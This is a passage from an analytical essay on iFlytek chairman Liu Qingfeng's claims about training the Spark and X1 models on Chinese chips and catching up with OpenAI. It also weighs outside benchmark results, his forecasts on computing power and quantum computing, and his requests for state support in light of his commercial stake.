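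At the conference the same day he made another comparison, which 华龙网's *从科大讯飞“1024”开发者节 看国产AI的技术跃迁和落地实践* (2026) quotes. He said iFlytek used to take a year to train a large new version when others needed three months, but that its training had since become four times as fast. Three months is again 25% of a year. Taken literally, the speed-up would put iFlytek level with its competitors, but the gain he described was in training on very long texts and may not carry over to other work.

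The most likely interpretation is that iFlytek closes most of the gap on one kind of training and then starts far behind on the next. If so, the delay recurs with each new kind of training, and a high percentage on last year's task is little guide to this year's. The comparison is also with the A800, an older chip. Liu says Chinese chips are nearly two generations behind Nvidia's current ones.

### First, only and independent

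iFlytek has often claimed to be the first or the only company to train on fully domestic computing power. As a general claim, "first" is wrong. In 2021 a team led by Huawei published PanGu-α, a Chinese language model with up to 200 billion parameters, which it had trained on 2,048 Ascend processors. The narrower claim that X1 was the first reasoning model trained this way is more plausible.

The claim that iFlytek has the only model of its kind has narrowed over time. In April 2025 China Daily (2025) called X1 the industry's only large language model trained entirely on Chinese infrastructure. A year later, iFlytek limited the claim in its annual report to "mainstream" general models, saying Spark was the only one trained this way. It defined mainstream as being among the top ten in China by app downloads or by share of contracts won through tenders, a definition that suits a company that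 sells a great deal to public bodies.

Other developers have moved in the same direction. Zhipu announced in January 2026 that it had trained GLM-Image entirely on Huawei hardware, though GLM-Image is an image generator, not a general language model. In June, National Business Daily asked in a headline whether LongCat 2.0, from the delivery company Meituan, could rewrite the story of Chinese computing power for trillion-parameter models. By October, Liu was saying that Huawei and iFlytek were the two main companies doing such training. This claim is more defensible and fits his complaint that too few others have joined in.

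In China Daily's *Applications drive iFlytek's smart tech expansion* (2026), Liu says foreign developers and governments choose iFlytek because its "independently controllable" system can train on both Nvidia's platforms and Chinese ones. This is consistent with his definition, since a company that can switch between two suppliers is safer than one tied to either. But a customer who trains on Nvidia chips through iFlytek's system is still as exposed to US government restrictions as before.

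iFlytek tells shareholders that it is working closely with Huawei on national AI models overseas, to "plant red flags" around the world and "seize ground". A customer abroad, such as a government in Southeast Asia, would still depend on a foreign supplier if it chose Huawei's Ascend chips over Nvidia's. Liu can offer that customer a second supplier, which is worth having, but by his own standard its AI would not be autonomous and controllable.

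## Competition with US companies and the state support he asks for

Liu's goal of making iFlytek a second supplier is more modest than his 2023 promise that it would catch up with OpenAI by specific dates. He has since conceded that the United States leads, and now asks customers and the Chinese state to support iFlytek for other reasons.

### The dated targets

Liu set the first target when he launched Spark on 6 May 2023. "We aim to exceed ChatGPT's capabilities in Chinese language by October 24," he said (Zhao, 2023, *China's iFLYTEK unveils AI model, vows to excel ChatGPT by October*). He promised a level similar to ChatGPT's in English. A few days later, iFLYTEK told investors it would judge the result with "scientific, systematic" tests (格隆匯, 2023, *科大訊飛(002230.SZ)星火大模型後續里程碑目標*).

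Liu's target gave an exact date but was less exact about which version of ChatGPT he meant. ChatGPT then ran on two models, GPT-3.5 for everyone and the stronger GPT-4 for paying users, and Liu turned out to mean GPT-3.5. That August he told a business forum that "we still have gaps" and set a second target, to "benchmark GPT-4" in the first half of 2024, according to Pandaily's *iFLYTEK's Liu Qingfeng* (2023). "Benchmark" probably translates 对标, the verb the company used for its ChatGPT target, which can mean either matching a rival or only measuring oneself against it.

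On 24 October Liu declared the first target met. He said Spark 3.0 beat GPT-3.5 in six abilities in Chinese and scored about the same on 48 tasks in English (Cao, *iFlytek says its large language model outperforms ChatGPT in Chinese*). He cited the Guoyan Institute of Economic Research for the claim that Spark was stronger overall. China Daily's *iFlytek unveils latest version of its large language model* (2023) says the institute is affiliated with a research centre of the State Council, China's cabinet. An outside test is better than none, but a state-linked economics institute is not ideal for comparing a Chinese company's model with an American one's.

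Liu admitted at the same event that Chinese models still had a "real gap" with GPT-4. A few weeks later, in *Dialogue with iFLYTEK Liu Cong* (Zhou, 2023), his head of research, Liu Cong, said part of the gap was GPT-4's ability to determine on its own when to call other programs to solve a complex problem. Liu Cong expected catching up to be a "protracted war".

iFlytek announced that it had reached GPT-4's level on 27 June 2024, just inside the deadline. By its own tests, Spark 4.0 beat GPT-4 Turbo in five respects but trailed in coding and in multimodal work, which combines text with images or sound, reports Dong (2024), in *iFlytek chairman touts latest AI Spark 4.0 model as comparable to GPT-4*. This is hard to square with Live Science's *New Chinese AI model 'better than industry leader' in key metrics*, which reported five months earlier that the previous Spark was already ahead of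 GPT-4 Turbo in both. OpenAI may have improved its model in between, or the earlier report, which relied on a Shanghai news site, may have garbled the claim.

Liu probably met the first target as he defined it and only partly met the second. In June 2024 he said the gap would "widen again" once GPT-5 came out, possibly to more than a year, because OpenAI would train a larger model for longer on more data.

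### Reasoning models and outside tests

In April 2025 iFlytek said in a blog post, cited by The Star, that its reasoning model X1 had matched OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 in overall performance. OpenAI had released o1's successor, o3, days before. 科大讯飞 (2026), a company filing, states that X1 had 70 billion parameters to R1's 671 billion and had caught up with o3 by July. If so, iFlytek had cut its delay in matching OpenAI's models from fifteen months for GPT-4 to about three for o3, which would be remarkable for a company training on slower chips.

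Outside tests are less favourable to Spark, though there seem to be few of them. The best-known favourable result dates back to August 2023, when a blind test of 600 questions by MIT Technology Review put Spark first in six of eight categories, according to China Daily (2025), but the test compared only Chinese models.

In the autumn of 2025, a laboratory at the University of Hong Kong's business school tested 37 Chinese and American models, including iFlytek's Spark 4.0 Ultra. The questions were in Chinese, which should have suited Spark. On problems that required using both a picture and text, Spark scored 68 and tied for 28th of the 32 models that could take part, while GPT-5 scored 91 and the older GPT-4o scored 84. Twenty-nine graduate students marked the open-ended answers to these problems. On mathematics problems from national and international olympiads, marked by three specialists,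 Spark scored 12 and tied for 27th of 37, while GPT-5 scored 48.

These results fit Liu's own account of June 2024 rather well. Spark 4.0 Ultra tied with GPT-4o in mathematics and fell well behind it on pictures, where he had said that Spark was weak. But the laboratory did not test X1, released in January 2025, and it found that reasoning models generally did much better than ordinary ones, so the test can't refute the claims about X1. Those claims may have meant little, though, because DeepSeek's R1 scored only 20 in mathematics and OpenAI's o3 scored 38, so a model that merely equalled R1 would still have been far behind OpenAI.

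Outsiders can now check the performance of iFlytek's models more easily. Global Times reports that iFlytek released X2.6 as open source in October 2026, and small X2.5 models can be downloaded from SparkLLM, the page for Spark models on the sharing site Hugging Face. For now, most comparisons come from the company. According to a National Business Daily column on iFlytek, the company says its 4-billion-parameter X2.6 model beats similar-sized models from Alibaba and Google on all eight measures iFlytek chose.

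OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an internal model in October 2026, and Liu, iFlytek's chairman, told National Business Daily that nobody had expected such fast progress. He attributed the past year's advances to larger models and more good data, and said there had been no great breakthrough in the underlying training methods. If he is right, iFlytek is at a disadvantage to companies with more computing power.

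### The "second option"

Liu accepted much of this in an interview with China Daily the same month. He said that the United States still leads in computing infrastructure and in pushing models to their limits, and that Alibaba's Qwen models have gained a large following abroad. iFlytek instead presents itself as a second option for developers around the world, a phrase that dates back at least to the release of X1.5 in November 2025. The company made bolder claims to shareholders in April 2026, telling them that its general models could match the world's top tier and that its education models were among the world's leaders.

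As a second option to American models, Spark only has to be good enough and available to customers who can't get those models or don't trust them. Its low scores in Hong Kong do little damage to that case, though they would undermine a claim to be ahead. Qwen and DeepSeek are a bigger problem, because they are also alternatives to American models and anyone can download them. iFlytek can add its experience of training on Chinese chips, which matters to a government that wants to build its own models but much less to one that only wants to use them.

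Liu says iFlytek has foreign customers because they have seen its products at work in China. By his figures, the company built about 70% of the country's demonstration zones for AI in education and supplies more than 90% of the AI applications in 800 counties and districts, where they help local doctors with diagnosis. He also says it accounts for over 80% of the AI models in China's energy sector and has the largest share among centrally owned state enterprises. He counts 600,000 developers abroad, in more than 220 countries and regions.

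The domestic figures provide little evidence of how well iFlytek competes with US companies. Cao pointed out in 2023 that OpenAI did not officially offer ChatGPT in mainland China, so iFlytek's rivals for these contracts were presumably other Chinese companies. Still, a foreign health ministry could reasonably prefer a system that hundreds of counties already use to one that scores higher in olympiad mathematics.

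The number of developers has grown from the 400,000 that Dong reported in June 2024, but the total doesn't show how many pay or have built anything people use. China Daily's examples from abroad are translation screens in Bangkok shopping centres and a multilingual assistant at one of the city's airports. Both draw on iFlytek's old strength in speech at least as much as on large models.

Liu expects to compete on equal terms with US companies in small models that run on a customer's own device. According to the National Business Daily column, he thinks such devices should eventually handle 60% of tasks alone and share another 30% with the cloud. He argues this largely cancels the American advantage in computing power. But he also says a company without a strong cloud model can't train a good small one. In that case, the shortage of computing power still limits iFlytek, if less directly.

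### Two forecasts

Liu told National Business Daily in October 2026 that Chinese computing power would match the best in the world within two years. The newspaper's account gives no reason for this timeline. In the same interview, he acknowledged that Chinese chips lag in memory bandwidth.

His record on this subject is poor. In August 2023 he announced that Huawei had matched Nvidia's A100, according to TechNode's *iFlytek poised to launch GPT-4 competitor* (2023). Yet by his own later figures, Huawei's chip still trained at only a quarter of the speed of Nvidia's A800, which is weaker than the A100, at the end of 2024. He may have meant raw calculating speed in 2023, but memory, connections and software slowed iFlytek down.

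The new forecast could be ambiguous in the same way. China might match the total computing power of American clusters by using more chips and more electricity, without matching Nvidia chip for chip. To match Nvidia's chips, Chinese designers would have to make up nearly two generations in two years while Nvidia keeps improving. The consultant Li Yangwei's doubts about Huawei's developer community also apply here. Gao Wen, who directs the Pengcheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, told the China Securities Journal in March 2026 that the supply of computing power was becoming the main obstacle to wider use of AI in China. He saw the US as stronger in basic models and theory, and China as stronger in engineering and applications.

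In his second forecast, Liu said computing power might increase thousands or tens of thousands of times if quantum computing can be combined with today's AI training methods within three to five years. Six months earlier he had spoken of five to ten years but declined to give a timetable, saying one would hamper research.

His reasons concern demand for computing more than quantum physics. China's daily token use rose from 100 billion in early 2024 to more than 140 trillion in March 2026, and he doubts that ordinary chips and power stations can keep up. 张 (2026), writing for the news site 环球网, quotes his estimate that AI's theoretical needs are at least ten thousand times the chips and energy now available on Earth. Liu also thinks that China starts on equal terms in combining AI with quantum computing, because this research doesn't need the advanced chips that Washington restricts.

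He was speaking at the launch of a company that iFlytek had founded with a spin-off from Tsinghua University. Its co-founder, the physicist Zhai Hui, reported that the Tsinghua team had trapped 10,064 atoms, compared with 6,100 at the California Institute of Technology. Each atom can serve as a qubit, the basic unit of a quantum computer. The partners also presented an AI program that rearranges more than 10,000 atoms within 20 milliseconds and another that helps correct errors.

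This is serious work, but it shows AI helping to build quantum computers, while Liu's forecast requires quantum computers to speed up AI. Zhai lists speeding up AI as something the company will explore. Physicists expect quantum computers to bring large speed-ups on particular kinds of problem, such as factoring large numbers, and training a language model is not an obvious candidate. Liu himself told the China Securities Journal that it would be inaccurate to say the field was about to enter commercial use, and that some teams might have no revenue for many years.

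### What he asks of the state

Liu's proposals to the National People's Congress in March 2025 followed from his argument about chips. He asked for special funding for companies that make Chinese AI chips and for those that train large models on them, according to *LLMs using domestic chips need of hour* (Ma, 2025). He also wanted the government to encourage state-owned enterprises to give priority to models trained on Chinese chips when they buy AI. He compared building an industry on foreign chips to "building a skyscraper on someone else's foundation".

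In 2026 he turned partly to AI's effects on work, mainly with his proposal for a social safety net. In March he also told the China Securities Journal that China should reform education and retraining, and make taxes and finance easier for people who run a company alone with the help of AI. He proposed subsidies for their computing power and software.

Other proposals were closer to iFlytek's business. Liu wanted the state to include AI services in basic public health care, set standards for the products it admits, and fund a national programme on AI for rare diseases. These may well be good for patients, but if iFlytek supplies as many county clinics as Liu says, it would be among the first to benefit.

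### The question of commercial interest

The plainest objection to Liu's 2025 proposals is that a rule favouring models trained on Chinese chips would have helped his own company, iFlytek. He said that its Spark model was the only publicly available large language model not trained on Nvidia chips, so at first the rule would have helped hardly any other developer. iFlytek already sold heavily to the state enterprises he wanted to influence.

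He also has a large personal stake. In mid-2026 Liu held 5.34% of iFlytek directly and another 2.67% through a company he controls, according to the half-year report, 科大讯飞 (2026). Together these shares were worth about 8.5 billion yuan at the price investors paid in April.

That month iFlytek sold new shares to 14 investors for 4 billion yuan. It set aside 2.4 billion for a computing platform and 800 million for its education model and related products, and kept most of the rest as working capital. The buyers included the state's AI investment fund, which paid about 850 million yuan for 19.2 million shares, and a state fund for industries with both military and civilian uses. The sale shows that state investors were already helping to pay for iFlytek's computing power. It doesn't prove that Liu's lobbying worked, since the special funding he had asked for was separate from these share purchases.

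Liu replies that the shared software for Chinese chips will never appear if every company waits for the others to pay for it. Judging by its accounts, iFlytek's own effort is expensive. It spent over 3 billion yuan on research and development in the first half of 2026, more than a quarter of its revenue, and made a net loss of 204 million yuan. Excluding one-off items, the loss was 637 million, up from 364 million a year earlier. Only part of the research and development spending went on adapting models to Chinese chips, but iFlytek could have chosen a less expensive goal if it only wanted an easy profit.

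The reply is a good argument for public money, but it supports some of his requests better than others. If the problem is that competitors benefit from work they didn't pay for, the state should fund work that competitors can use, such as open training software and published solutions to faults. This funding would help iFlytek without excluding anyone.

Purchasing priority for models trained on Chinese chips is harder to defend. It would give Alibaba or DeepSeek a reason to train on those chips, which Liu says he wants, but state enterprises might end up with weaker models, and suppliers could keep what they learned to themselves. Publishing a model's weights, as iFlytek did with X2.6, mainly helps people who want to use the model. A laboratory starting to train on Ascend would gain more from the training code and a record of what went wrong.
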